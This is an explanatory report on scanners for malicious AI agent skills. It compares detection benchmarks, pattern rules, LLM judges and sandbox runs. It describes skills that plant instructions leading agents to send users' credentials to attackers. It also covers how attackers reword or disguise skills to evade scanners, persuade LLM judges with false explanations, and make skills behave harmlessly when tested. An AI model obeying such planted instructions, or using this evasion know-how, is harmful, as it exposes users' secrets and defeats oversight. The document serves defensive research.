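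Balancing malicious against benign skills reduced the false-positive rate to 43.3%. Wang and colleagues also removed standard phrases that the makers of some collections had left in their attacks, but the gap remained. They caution that these tests can't identify a single cause because the sources differ in so many ways.

One of the held-back sources, the ATR Skill Security Benchmark, shows how such a detector would perform in use, because only 21 of its 476 skills are malicious. In a separate run with only this source held back, the detector caught 20 of the 21 but also flagged 288 benign skills. Its precision was therefore 6.5%, meaning that 6.5% of the skills it flagged were malicious, compared with 4.4% of all skills in the benchmark.

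People who write detection rules by hand test them on the skills they have, remove rules that cause false alarms there, and add rules for attacks that got through. A scanner that uses such rules can therefore do better on familiar collections, just as a trained model can. SkillFortify, a public scanner with its own companion test set, had a recall of 25.3% on the three held-back sources, which included that test set. On the other two sources, recall fell to 16.7% and the false-positive rate rose from 49.9% to 59.8%.

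NVIDIA's SkillSpector and Cisco's scanner had the opposite problem and missed nearly all the malicious skills. On the held-back sources, SkillSpector flagged none of the 839 malicious skills and 0.6% of the benign ones, while Cisco's scanner flagged 2.5% and 1.1%. The test put both scanners at a disadvantage because they received only a copy of SKILL.md, without any bundled scripts, and SkillSpector also ran without its language model. Wang and colleagues counted a SkillSpector result as an alarm only if it said "do not install". Under the scoring described earlier, a skill with two high-severity findings in its instructions gets only "caution". When Wang and colleagues counted "caution" as well, SkillSpector's recall on the whole benchmark rose from 3.3% to 15.1%, and its false-positive rate rose from 0.2% to 4.2%.

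### Four results for one scanner

Cisco's scanner without a language model took part in four of these benchmarks, and its recall ranged from 6% to 91%.

| Benchmark | What the test counted or examined | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision if 1% are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Devil Wears Markdown* | Any alert | 91% | 55% | 1.6% |
| *MalSkillBench* | Static mode | 36% | 10% | 3.6% |
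| *AgentTrap* | Static rules on the whole skill folder | 29% | 10% | 2.8% |
| *MaliciousSkillBench*, all sources | High or critical findings in SKILL.md only | 6% | 1% | 8% |

Much of this range probably comes from how the researchers used the scanner. *The Devil Wears Markdown* took half of its malicious skills from *MalSkillBench*. If half of the 80 malicious skills in its final test also came from there, the scanner must have flagged at least 33 of those 40 (83%), even if it caught every skill from the other source. But the scanner's recall on the full *MalSkillBench* was 36%. The samples are too similar for the attacks alone to explain this difference. More likely, one test counted every alert and the other used a stricter standard.

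When Wang and colleagues counted medium-severity findings as well as high and critical ones, the Cisco scanner's recall rose from 6.4% to 12.7% and its false-positive rate from 0.8% to 2.5%. Their test used version 1.4.0 of the YARA-X engine, although the scanner's stated minimum is 1.10. They report that the scanner's analysers still ran, but a properly installed copy might give different results.

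The last column makes the four results comparable. The strictest setting has the best precision, but it misses 94 of every 100 malicious skills. The most sensitive setting misses nine, but it sends more than half of all benign skills to human review. At a 1% base rate, fewer than one alarm in ten would be real in each of the four tests.

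## Why text rules can be evaded

The benchmarks in the previous section tested scanners on fixed collections of skills, but a real attacker can read the published rules, rewrite a flagged skill, and scan it again. Evasion is possible for three reasons. Many different wordings can make an agent do the same thing. The same wording can be legitimate in one skill and theft in another. And a scanner checks only the text it reads, at the time of the scan. Better engineering can close many of the gaps in what a scanner reads, but it helps much less with the first two problems.

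### Many wordings for one act

Whoever writes a rule has to guess what text a malicious skill will contain, which is harder for English than for program code. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warns developers against blocklists of known bad phrases because there are "infinite ways to rephrase an attack".

David C writes about prompt injection in material that a model should treat only as data. Developers can make such attacks harder by marking the material as data, but this doesn't work for a skill, because the agent is supposed to follow the skill's text.

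Suppose a request has five parts and there are ten common ways to word each part. A single regular expression with 50 alternatives can match all 10⁵, or 100,000, resulting sentences, so the number of possible sentences isn't the main obstacle. The expression fails when an attacker uses an eleventh wording for one part, or omits a part that the agent can work out for itself.

A finite list of strings could catch every wording if it included one as common as "the", but it would then flag almost every skill. A list narrow enough to let ordinary skills through will also miss some requests that an agent would obey, such as text C in the earlier example.

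Adding more rules doesn't necessarily help. *The Devil Wears Markdown* started with 115,209 general-purpose rules and kept 58,674 after removing duplicates and unusable ones. As the previous section showed, alert counts from general YARA rules still ranked malicious skills no better than chance.

Some attacks don't mention the harmful act. The same paper describes research in which a skill led a coding agent, during otherwise normal programming work, to recommend software packages chosen by the attacker. A rule that looks for secrets and destinations finds neither in such a skill.

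### The same text in honest and malicious skills

Snyk's *Why Your “Skill Scanner” Is Just False Security (and Maybe Malware)* (2026) gives the example of a skill that requests shell access (permission to run commands on the computer). This may be reasonable for a tool that deploys software but is alarming in a recipe finder. A rule based only on this request will flag both skills or neither.

Suppose 1,000 skills contain the same passage that sends a key to whatever address is in the skill's settings, and ten of those skills are malicious. A rule that matches the passage catches all ten but also raises 990 false alarms, and removing the rule means missing all ten. A rule that looks only at this passage can't distinguish the malicious skills from the others, so the scanner needs other information, such as who owns the address, what the skill is for and what its user agreed to.

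Some of that information may be elsewhere in the folder. *The Devil Wears Markdown* cites a study of credential leaks in skills in which 76.3% of cases required analyzing the description and the program together. Leaks can be accidental, so the figure doesn't measure theft, but it suggests that matching isolated lines is often not enough.

An official skill can look suspicious too. Anthropic's skills for Word, Excel and PowerPoint files include a script that runs LibreOffice, a free office program, in environments that block a type of connection it needs. The script gets around the block by loading an extra library into LibreOffice, which changes how the program behaves. *The sorry state of skill distribution*, by the security company Trail of Bits, says it is hard to imagine a skill doing anything more suspicious. A pattern rule in Cisco's scanner rated the behaviour MEDIUM, and the scanner's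 LLM judge rated it LOW.

The pattern rule correctly flagged the script's behavior as unusual and potentially dangerous. But the same lines in a malicious skill would also trigger a MEDIUM alert, which isn't severe enough for a skill to lose Cisco's "safe" label. If Cisco raised the severity to HIGH, the scanner would label Anthropic's skills unsafe.

Trail of Bits thinks the script's explanation persuaded the LLM judge. That explanation is probably true, but an attacker can write an equally convincing false one. The alert has some value even though the skill is benign. Trail of Bits warns that an intruder who substituted a different library could get the skill to load it.

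### Text the scanner doesn't read

A scanner's result applies only to the files it opened. Some scanners skip files to save time and money. Trail of Bits notes that a large skill can fill a language model's context, which makes the scan expensive and the model less precise about the parts that matter most. But an attacker can then use the skipped files for text that the agent will read.

The verdict also applies only to the skill's text at the time of the scan. If a skill tells the agent to follow instructions on a web page, the page's owner can change those instructions later without touching the skill. The Hacker News (2026) reports that after scanners had passed a harmless test skill made by the security firm AIR, the firm changed outside content that the skill relied on. AIR, which was launching its own skill marketplace, claims to have reached about 26,000 agents, but nobody has confirmed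 that figure.

The weakness exists even if the true number is much smaller. The Paperclip copies described earlier show that criminals also change skills after publication. This affects an LLM judge as much as a pattern rule, since neither can check content added to a page after the scan.

### What the undecidability results prove

Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that no program can detect malicious programs perfectly. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, proved this for viruses, which are programs that copy themselves into other programs. If a perfect detector existed, someone could write a program that runs the detector on itself and then does the opposite of what the result predicts. If the detector labels the program a virus, the program does nothing, so it isn't one. If the detector labels it harmless, it infects other programs. The detector is wrong in both cases,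 so a perfect one cannot exist.

A similar argument shows that no program can detect credential theft perfectly. Suppose a program runs another program, P, without network access so that P can't send anything, then sends the user's key to a stranger once P finishes. The combined program steals the key only if P finishes. A perfect theft detector could therefore determine whether any program ever finishes, but Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do this in every case.

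In *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, Evans uses the same method for viruses and notes that Rice's theorem makes the result general. According to this theorem, no program can decide in every case whether another program has a given non-trivial behaviour, meaning one that some programs have and others don't. Sending a password to a stranger is one such behaviour.

Rice's theorem applies to an idealised computer with unlimited memory. On a real computer, one could in principle check whether a program finishes by running it for as many steps as the computer has possible states. Evans points out that even a tiny computer has too many states for anyone to do this in practice.

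More importantly, undecidability implies only that any detector that always gives an answer must be wrong about at least one possible program. It doesn't determine how often the detector will be wrong. One scanner could be right about all 60,000 skills in a registry and wrong only about a contrived one that nobody has published, while another could be wrong about half the registry. Both outcomes are consistent with Rice's theorem, so only measurements on actual skills can show which scanner is better.

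The theorem also gives no reason to replace pattern rules with an LLM judge, because an LLM judge is a program too and can't be perfect either. Cohen didn't conclude that detection was useless. He noted that a suitable scheme can detect any particular virus, although a suitable virus can get around any particular scheme. The narrow rule for ClawHavoc is an example of such detection, and the TradingView skills that used a new server are an example of such evasion.

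By 2007, researchers had built malware detectors that analysed what code would do instead of just matching text. That year, Moser, Kruegel and Kirda disguised compiled programs so that static analysis tools could not work out certain values, and showed that the disguised programs could evade these detectors. They concluded that static analysis alone "might no longer be sufficient" to identify malware.

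That result applies directly to scripts and compiled files in a skill. However, a skill registry can refuse anything a reviewer can't read, which antivirus programs often can't do because commercial software is usually compiled. Most skills consist of markdown and short scripts, so this rule would exclude few useful ones.

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) studies filters on text entering or leaving a language model. Syntactic filters look for specific patterns, while semantic filters are supposed to judge meaning. A program can always determine whether a pattern is present, so the undecidability results don't rule out syntactic filtering. But text that passes a syntactic filter can still have a forbidden meaning, for instance if someone has encoded the text.

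Glukhov and colleagues also prove an impossibility result that doesn't depend on unlimited memory, because it holds for texts of limited length. For any permitted text and any forbidden text, there is a code that turns the forbidden text into the permitted one. If the reader may know any such code, a filter can't rule out that a harmless-looking text has a forbidden meaning, so it would have to permit everything or nothing.

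This proof is about filtering a model's output, where the filter has no information about which codes the reader knows. Encoding is less of a problem for skills, because the agent has to decode the text using a method it already has or one that the skill explains or points to. A scanner can decode common encodings and look for explanations of others, but by Rice's theorem no program can recognise every possible decoder.

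### Twenty attempts against a scanner with 90% recall

A benchmark counts each malicious skill once, but an attacker whose skill fails can change it and try again. If a scanner catches each variant with probability *r*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* variants passes is

1 − *rⁿ*.

With *r* = 0.9 and *n* = 20, this is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. The chance of eventual success depends heavily on both numbers:

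| Chance of catching each variant | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 41% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |

To keep an attacker's chance below 5% over 20 attempts, the scanner would need to catch each variant with a probability of about 99.7%.

In practice, though, the attempts are not independent. A pattern rule matches its string every time the string appears, so if an attacker makes 20 variants but leaves a listed server address in all of them, the scanner catches all 20. Suppose nine out of ten attackers always include a listed string and the tenth never does. The scanner's recall on first attempts is 90%, but a randomly chosen attacker's chance of success stays at 10% regardless of the number of attempts, far below the 88% figure.

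An estimate that treats evasion attempts as independent is too low for an attacker who learns from each failure. Suppose the probability of being caught falls from 90% on the first attempt to 80%, 70%, 60% and 50% on the next four. The chance that at least one of the five variants passes is then 1 − (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5), or 85%, compared with 41% if each attempt independently had a 90% chance of being caught.

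An attacker can easily learn to evade a scanner that is open source and reports which rule matched. Cohen warned in 1984 that an attacker who knows a detector's threshold can stay below it. In June 2026, Trail of Bits got malicious test skills past ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners used by skills.sh. It needed less than an hour to devise and build three of the four skills.

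Trail of Bits employs security experts, so its result doesn't show how quickly an ordinary criminal would succeed. But it suggests that the independent calculation underestimates a skilled attacker who can inspect the scanner. The result applies to more than text rules, because several of the scanners also used language models.

A registry can make evasion harder by limiting repeated attempts. If a scanner has a 90% chance of catching each variant, an attacker has an 88% chance of getting at least one through in 20 independent attempts, but only a 27% chance in three. David C recommends logging failed actions in AI systems, because an attacker will probably need several tries and the early ones may reveal the attack. A registry could likewise log rejected uploads and review accounts that keep submitting slight variations.

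This works only if the attacker has to practise on the registry's own scanner. If the scanner is public, the attacker can make the first 19 attempts on their own computer and upload only the twentieth. The registry could keep some of its rules private and change them from time to time. Cohen made the related suggestion of an adaptive threshold that an attacker can't easily determine.

### Snyk's test of Skill Defender

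Snyk tested Skill Defender, a scanner that relied on a fixed list of suspicious strings, and published the results on 11 February 2026. Skill Defender was itself a skill that users could install from ClawHub. Snyk wrote a test skill called vercel, which looked like a tool for deploying websites on the Vercel platform but secretly sent the computer's hostname (its name on a network) to a remote server. Snyk then used Google's Gemini CLI to run Skill Defender on the installed skills.

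| Skill | Skill Defender's verdict | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| vercel, the malicious test skill | Clean | 0 |
| Skill Defender itself | Dangerous | 20 |

Skill Defender missed the test skill because the code that sent the hostname didn't match any string on its list. It flagged itself because its reference files contained the patterns it searches for, much as the earlier rule flagged a security guide. The developer could prevent this false alarm by exempting those files by their hashes. Exempting them by file or folder name would be unsafe, because an attacker could use the same name.

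The test shows that Skill Defender can miss a simple transfer of data. It doesn't show how often Skill Defender misses credential theft, because it used only one skill and the data was a hostname, not a credential. A rule that looks for passwords or API keys wouldn't be expected to match that skill, though a rule that looks for data sent to an unknown server might have.

Snyk also sells a rival scanner, mcp-scan, which uses a language model. Snyk claims that mcp-scan can catch the vercel skill, but it doesn't show the scan result. It also claims that simple pattern matching missed the "vast majority" of the critical problems in its ToxicSkills audit, but it doesn't give a count. The reported results for Skill Defender are credible because their cause is easy to understand, but they are weak evidence that Snyk's product is better.

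Snyk found that another scanner on ClawHub, SkillGuard, was itself malicious. It tried to install a harmful program while claiming to update its definitions, and ClawHub later removed it. A scanner installed as a skill has the agent's permissions, like any other skill, so users should get their scanner from a source they already trust instead of from the registry they want to check.

### Closing the gaps in coverage

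**Strict file formats** give attackers fewer places to hide something. ClawHub distributes only certain file types and doesn't allow archives or compiled programs. Trail of Bits says this greatly limits the possible attacks without meaningfully limiting what skills can do. It also submitted a strict mode for Cisco's scanner, which checks a skill against the format's specification and disallows files the scanner can't examine.

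Images need separate treatment because many skills include them and an agent may be able to read instructions inside them. A registry could extract the text from each image and run its rules on that text. If extraction fails, the registry could send the skill to a human reviewer.

Glukhov and colleagues describe a more restrictive solution, which is to allow only texts approved in advance. A company could do this for skills by keeping a list of approved hashes. Changing even one character of a skill changes its hash, so an attacker can't get an altered skill past the check. However, someone has to review every skill and update, which may be manageable for a company with 50 skills but not for a public registry with tens of thousands.

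A scanner should have **full file coverage**, which means opening everything in the folder. Trail of Bits found that the parts of Cisco's scanner that don't use a language model ignored hidden files and checked the files mentioned in SKILL.md rather than the whole folder. If a scanner skips anything, such as the oversized README in omnicogg, it should give the verdict "incomplete" instead of "safe".

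Text rules are useful here because they take little compute. A scanner can usually run them over all the files, even if it has to limit how much it gives to a language model. It should also join the text files before applying some of the rules, to catch a source and a sink in different files.

A scanner can open a file and still miss an attack if it has no rules for the file's programming language. Cisco's full set of pattern and code checks originally covered only Python and Bash, a language for shell scripts. Trail of Bits submitted support for JavaScript and TypeScript, but every further language needs its own patterns. Until those exist, a registry could limit scripts to the languages its scanner supports.

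**Normalised text** is a copy of the text that the scanner puts into a standard form before searching for matches. The scanner can convert capitals to lower case, reduce runs of spaces and line breaks to single spaces, remove invisible characters, replace special versions of letters with ordinary ones, and decode common encodings. A rule then needs to match only one form of each string. Without this step, trivial differences in spelling or layout can defeat a rule even though the agent would still interpret the text correctly.

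The scanner should search the original text as well as the normalised text, because an unusual number of invisible characters can be a warning sign. The agent and the user should also receive the original, because normalisation can damage legitimate text, for example by replacing Russian letters with similar-looking Latin ones. Normalisation doesn't help with paraphrases, since "saved settings" and "stored preferences" remain different strings.

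Pinned versions ensure the user installs the same files the scanner examined. The installer records the hash of the scanned folder and refuses any other version. This would protect existing users when a publisher changes a skill, but it would also delay useful updates until someone had scanned them.

Pinning a skill by its hash doesn't stop the web pages it links to from changing. The Hacker News advises defenders to vet what a skill points to as well as what it contains. A registry could require publishers to include any outside instructions in the skill's folder, so that the scanner can read them and the hash covers them. It could also pin downloaded programs by their hashes. Skills that need live information, such as a weather forecast, can get it as data without fetching new instructions.

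Skills need rescanning when either the skill or the rules change. If a registry scans each new version before release, users aren't exposed to a changed skill until the next scheduled scan. If it only scans weekly, a malicious change made at a random time goes unexamined for three and a half days on average. Daily scans reduce this to 12 hours. The registry should also run new rules on old skills, because a rule written after one attack may find copies of it that have been available for months.

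Text C would still pass all these checks. It is a short markdown file in an allowed format, and the scanner can read all of it before installation and after every update. Trail of Bits acknowledges that its strict mode doesn't stop persuasive instructions in a skill that follows the specification.

### Attackers who didn't hide

Trail of Bits concludes that neither scanning nor analysis by a language model can reliably detect malicious skills, and it advises people with sensitive systems to avoid public marketplaces altogether. That advice is reasonable for anyone who expects a skilled attacker. But many attackers who published skills in 2026 made little effort to avoid text rules, as the readable malware instructions in ClawHavoc showed.

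Attackers often kept using the same methods after researchers exposed them. Unit 42 found that attackers were still using the campaign's original server to deliver malware through new skills more than three months after the first public report.

In July 2026, Ji and colleagues reported that the best static scanner's detection rate on real malicious skills fell from 99% to 10% after they disguised the skills with a tool called SkillCloak. The scanner was fragile, though it could catch nearly all of these attacks as criminals had originally published them.

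The 99% doesn't mean the scanner would catch nearly all credential theft. The real skills came from *MalSkillBench*, where most of them delivered malware, and careful attackers may be more common than these public cases suggest.

Rules still make attacks more work. Without them, someone can publish 300 copies of a malicious skill with the same server address and leave them up. Once a registry blocks that address, the attacker has to set up another server and change every copy. If the registry also blocks the common wording and the publishing account, the attacker has to replace those too. This won't stop a determined person, but it takes them time and may leave fewer malicious skills for users to install.

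Evading the rules could take less effort if criminals start using tools that rewrite skills automatically, as SkillCloak does. Broad rules would then raise many false alarms and still miss most of the rewritten skills. A narrow rule for a known server address would still be worth running, because it takes little computing time, rarely flags a legitimate skill, and catches anyone who hasn't changed the address.

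## What rules add when combined with other checks

Pattern rules can improve detection when a scanner also has an LLM judge or a sandbox, but the benefit depends on how the scanner combines the results. In one experiment, rule findings halved a language model's recall when they were its only extra evidence, and raised it slightly when the model also had a sandbox record. Rules can also save money by selecting which skills get further checks, although any malicious skill the rules miss is then not checked again.

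### Rule findings as evidence for a language model

*The Devil Wears Markdown* compares existing scanners and also tests its own detector, in which several language-model agents examine a skill and one gives the verdict. The researchers tested four versions on the same 140 skills, changing only the evidence the agents received.

The rule findings came from the general YARA collections and Microsoft's regular expressions. The sandbox record came from a separate agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, which tried each skill for up to five minutes. It was told to use dummy data, skip dangerous steps and record what it skipped.

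| Evidence besides the skill's text | Malicious flagged (of 80) | Recall | Benign flagged (of 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 0.68 | 21 |
| Rule findings | 28 | 0.35 | 3 |
| Sandbox record | 63 | 0.79 | 5 |
| Both | 68 | 0.85 | 5 |

The researchers call the version with rule findings "conservative" and say the two kinds of evidence complement each other. They don't test why rule findings alone lead to so many missed detections.

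One plausible reason is that the YARA rules match harmless text in most skills, as the benchmark results showed. The agent that gives the verdict also has instructions not to treat a sensitive operation as proof of bad intent. The agent may therefore have dismissed the alerts one by one and examined the rest of the text less closely. The timings fit this explanation, since the median analysis took 95 seconds with rule findings and 320 seconds with the text alone.

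With a sandbox record, the detector can treat a high sandbox score as enough for a malicious verdict. Harmless-looking rule findings would then matter less, while useful ones could still draw attention to a suspicious line in a skill with a low sandbox score. This is also an inference, but it fits the results. The version with both kinds of evidence kept all 63 detections, added five and raised no new false alarms.

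Five extra detections are weak evidence that the rules helped. If the rules made no difference, five changes would still all go in the same direction about one time in 16. Each version ran only once, and a language model can give a different verdict on the same evidence when run again.

The sandbox record improved the results much more, but some of the improvement may come from Opus 4.8 recognising an attack as it read the skill, rather than from what the skill did when run. If the sandbox agent skips a clearly dangerous command from the skill's own files, the scoring system still gives that command at least 85 points out of 100, and 35 are enough for a malicious verdict.

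The remaining false alarms include a skill called research-lookup, which sends the user's OpenRouter key to OpenRouter, the service that issued it. The detector mistook this proper use of a key for theft. Its final verdict was "malware", with a score of 92, even though the skill's sandbox score was only 27.5 and the detector's report described the installation command as benign.

### Adding alarms or removing them

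Scanners differ in whether the language model can overrule the rules. In *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) examined this in the source code of several tools. In the mode of Cisco's scanner that they tested, the model can add findings or raise their severity but can't remove a rule's finding. NVIDIA's SkillSpector has a second model pass that keeps only the findings it confirms.

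Suppose the rules catch 90% of malicious skills and flag 30% of benign ones, while the judge catches 90% and flags 10%. If their errors are independent, a scanner that raises an alarm when either one objects has

recall = 1 − (0.1 × 0.1) = 99% and false-positive rate = 1 − (0.7 × 0.9) = 37%.

A scanner that requires both to object has

recall = 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and false-positive rate = 0.3 × 0.1 = 3%.

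In practice, different checks make some of the same errors, so the differences are usually smaller. But the first calculation helps explain why adding a language model to Cisco's scanner doesn't necessarily reduce its false alarms.

Yang and colleagues tested six detectors on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills. Detectors that used a language model were generally more accurate than those that used only rules, and their results varied less between datasets. The best one missed 7.0% of the malicious skills and flagged 6.3% of the benign ones. But accuracy also depended heavily on the choice of model. On one set of real skills, Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard had an F1 of 0.79 with Qwen3.6 and 0.16 with DeepSeek-V4.

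Some misses occurred because a model noticed the malicious instruction and then dismissed it as harmless or outside its task. A scanner could reduce such misses by letting the model dismiss broad rule matches, such as a request to an outside address, but not a match with a known attack server.

### SkillSieve's three stages

*SkillSieve* (Hou and Yang, 2026) describes a scanner that uses rules to decide which skills a language model reads. Its first stage combines about 60 pattern rules with simple checks of the code, the skill's name and the wording of SKILL.md. Together, they give each skill a risk score between 0 and 1, and any skill that scores below 0.3 passes as safe.

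The second stage gives the remaining skills to the language model Kimi 2.5, which answers four separate questions:

- Do the instructions match the skill's stated purpose?
- Do they tell the agent to hide anything or bypass a safeguard?
- Does the skill need the permissions it requests?
- Do its scripts and commands do what SKILL.md describes?

SkillSieve sends skills with a high combined score to three other models, which vote on whether each skill is safe. If they disagree, SkillSieve gives each model the others' evidence and they vote again. If the second vote is two to one for "safe", SkillSieve still treats the skill as malicious until a person reviews it.

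Hou and Yang tested the system on 390 skills.

| After this stage | Malicious still flagged (of 55) | Benign still flagged (of 335) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and simple checks | 55 | 106 | 34% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 55 | 28 | 66% |
| Three-model vote | 52 | 5 | 91% |

The later stages removed 101 of the 106 false alarms but also dropped three malicious skills. If 1% of the skills in a registry were malicious, about 39% of alarms would be real at the same error rates, a far higher share than with the rule-only scanners in the benchmarks.

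The perfect recall of the first stage is less impressive than it looks. Hou and Yang set the threshold at 0.3 after finding that the lowest-scoring malicious skill in this same benchmark had 0.35. They chose a low threshold because the later stages can't recover a skill that the first has cleared. If *r*₁ is the first stage's recall and *r*₂ is the share of the remaining malicious skills that the later stages catch, then

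overall recall = *r*₁ × *r*₂.

If new attacks reduced *r*₁ to 80% and *r*₂ stayed at 94.5%, overall recall would be 76%, and even perfect later stages could raise it only to 80%.

The system also caught all 100 disguised credential-stealing skills that Hou and Yang built, but when they analyzed the techniques individually, an encoded attack scored only 0.35. An attacker who could get that score just below 0.30 would avoid the language models.

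The first stage processed 49,592 ClawHub skills in 31 minutes on a $440 computer and sent 6,871 (14%) to the language models. Hou and Yang estimate an average cost of $0.006 per skill, or $297 for the whole archive. They also estimate $0.04 for each skill that reaches the models, so sending every skill would cost about $2,000. A large registry might reasonably pay the difference so that no skill passes on the rules alone.

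The language model is especially useful for material unlike what the rules were written to handle. The first stage flagged 14 of 52 packages for the workplace platform Feishu. It misclassified long web addresses as encoded text and timestamps as delayed attacks, and it also matched a warning about prompt injection. The second stage cleared 13 of the packages and left one flagged because it stored a secret in an unprotected file.

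### ClawHub's procedure from February to November 2026

ClawHub first relied on VirusTotal's language model for its verdicts. According to OpenClaw's announcement of February 2026, ClawHub handled each new skill as follows:

1. ClawHub packed the files into an archive in a standard way and computed its hash.
2. It looked up the hash at VirusTotal. If VirusTotal had already analysed an identical archive, ClawHub used the existing verdict.
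3. Otherwise, it uploaded the archive for antivirus scanning and for Code Insight, VirusTotal's language-model analysis.
4. A "benign" verdict from Code Insight approved the skill. "Suspicious" added a warning, and "malicious" blocked downloads.
5. ClawHub rescanned all active skills every day.

Hash lookup matches only exact copies, so Code Insight had to assess anything new. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) describes a fake Yahoo Finance skill that no antivirus engine flagged. Code Insight, which used Google's Gemini 3 Flash, started from SKILL.md and detected that the required "setup" would download and run untrusted code. OpenClaw warned that the scans would not catch everything and that malicious instructions in natural language would not trigger a virus signature.

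By the end of May, the final verdict on a skill came from ClawHub's own system, ClawScan. Koc and colleagues describe it in *ClawHub Security Signals* as a language model that receives the results of static rules, VirusTotal and SkillSpector, along with information about the skill's origin. GPT-5.5 produced 99.6% of the verdicts in their 31 May snapshot. ClawHub states on its audit pages that ClawScan does not execute the skill, so this procedure does not include a sandbox run.

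ClawScan rated 206 skills malicious. VirusTotal had flagged 150 of these and SkillSpector had flagged 14. Of the 25,504 skills that ClawScan rated suspicious, SkillSpector had flagged 75%. These figures show how often each scanner's findings accompanied a verdict, but not which scanner was right, because ClawScan received those findings as input. IT Brief UK reports that one skill with 173 SkillSpector findings was rated only "suspicious".

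Yang and colleagues collected SkillSpector's reports from ClawHub and found that the scanner advised against installing 45.8% of the skills, so ClawHub could hardly have blocked every skill that a scanner flagged.

In September 2026, OpenClaw's *Security Audits* listed SkillSpector, AI-Infra-Guard, VirusTotal and ClawScan's risk analysis. VirusTotal now supplied supporting evidence, and ClawScan used static rule findings as internal context, which could not block an installation by themselves. By late November, the page no longer listed VirusTotal and gave no reason for the change, so VirusTotal may still be used without being listed. The page does mention a static scanner among the components in ClawScan's technical tests.

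ClawHub also rejects any skill that contains compiled Python files, because the current version of AI-Infra-Guard, a more sophisticated check, can't inspect them. No judge can overturn this simple rule, and applying it doesn't require inferring anyone's intention.

VirusTotal and ClawScan together have not caught everything, since both were in use while ClawHub offered the five malicious skills that Unit 42 found.

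### SkillDetonate and the marked secret

Ji and colleagues, whose SkillCloak tool defeated the static scanners, also built a detector that doesn't depend on a skill's appearance. SkillDetonate lets an agent follow the skill in a sandbox and tracks what happens to the secrets it reads:

1. When the agent or a script opens a file on a list of sensitive files, the sandbox returns a unique marker in place of the contents. The real secret never enters the sandbox.
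2. If a program reads marked data and then writes another file, SkillDetonate marks that file too. Compressing or encoding the data doesn't remove the mark, because the detector tracks which program read and wrote each file.
3. The marker also enters the language model's context. If the agent later includes it in a command, SkillDetonate knows which file it came from.
4. If marked data goes to an address outside a list of trusted destinations, SkillDetonate reports a theft.

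A second policy covers skills that write outside permitted folders or run programs from untrusted sources. SkillDetonate also watches for instruction files that a skill creates during the run, and gives them to the agent to follow.

SkillDetonate still uses lists of file locations and destinations, but it checks them against what the agent does in a sandbox. This should help with text C, the skill that asks for the user's "saved settings". A text rule catches that request only if the rule's author anticipated the phrase. In the sandbox, the agent has to pick a particular file before it can send anything, so SkillDetonate can catch the skill however the request is worded, provided the agent complies and the file is on the sensitive list.

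The honest weather skill remains a problem, because SkillDetonate would report it unless the weather service's address were on the trusted list.

Ji and colleagues tested the detector on 150 constructed malicious skills and 50 benign ones, each in its original form and in two disguised forms. It caught 96.7% of the malicious versions and flagged 2% of the benign ones, or 3 of 150. Turning off the tracking of secrets raised the false-positive rate to 16%. Removing the step that follows newly created instructions reduced detection of one disguised form from 95% to 30%.

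SkillDetonate caught 87.6% of 622 real malicious skills in their original form, and 83.8% and 90.5% in the two disguised forms. Ji and colleagues started with 703 skills and excluded 81 whose attack they couldn't reproduce in a single Linux sandbox. If the detector missed all 81, its recall on the originals would be 78%. Most real skills in this collection deliver malware, so the result is weaker evidence about skills that steal a credential directly. The researchers give no false-positive rate for real benign skills.

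### What a sandbox run doesn't show

**Untriggered behaviour** caused most of SkillDetonate's misses on real skills. The agent read the malicious instruction but didn't carry it out, so there was no theft to observe. Refusing protects the user, but it can also make a malicious skill look harmless in a test. The detector in *The Devil Wears Markdown* avoids part of this problem by counting a refused command as evidence against the skill, but this relies on the agent's judgement.

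Other attacks failed because the sandbox lacked something they needed, such as a working server, an account or an API key. A skill may also run harmlessly if it detects a test. Ji and colleagues suggest more realistic environments, imitation online services and an agent trained to carry out every branch of the instructions. None of these can guarantee that a run will reveal everything a skill can do.

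Time and computation limit sandbox testing more than they limit rules. SkillDetonate took 153 seconds and about 14,100 tokens (the word fragments that a model processes) per skill. At that speed, testing 60,000 skills would take one sandbox 106 days, or 100 sandboxes about a day. Testing only the 14% that SkillSieve's first stage flagged would take one sandbox about 15 days. A registry could also test a random sample of the unflagged 86% to estimate how many attacks its rules miss.

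**Variation between runs** is hard to assess because *The Devil Wears Markdown* ran each skill in the sandbox only once, and it acknowledges that the agent might try different actions in another run. If each run independently has a 60% chance of triggering an attack, three runs have a 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%, chance of triggering it at least once. But if the agent refuses every time, or the attack needs a server that no longer exists, more runs won't trigger it.

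### What each check needs and misses

| Check | Needs | Examines | Often misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | A list of patterns; under 0.1 seconds per skill in SkillSieve | Text and code in the files | New wording, and secrets or destinations that the files don't name |
| LLM judge | A capable model; 2 to 5 seconds per skill in SkillSieve's second stage | The meaning of the text and whether a request fits the skill's purpose | Content outside the files, and threats that it notices but dismisses |
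| Sandbox run | An isolated machine, an agent and fake secrets; 153 seconds in SkillDetonate | Files opened, programs run and data sent | Steps the agent doesn't take, and attacks that need a missing service |

Rules and sandbox runs complement each other because they fail for different reasons. Cisco's scanner caught 98.6% of the real malicious skills in their original form, while SkillDetonate caught 87.6%. After the disguise that reduced Cisco's result to 10.1%, SkillDetonate still caught 83.8%. A registry that raised an alarm when either tool flagged a skill would therefore have caught at least 98.6% of the originals and at least 83.8% of the disguised versions.

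That combination would also include the false alarms from both tools. Each flagged only one of the 50 benign skills in their original form, but Cisco's scanner had false-positive rates of about 10% and 55% in other benchmarks. A registry could limit false alarms by letting only narrow rules raise an alarm on their own and using broad rules only to decide which skills to run first.
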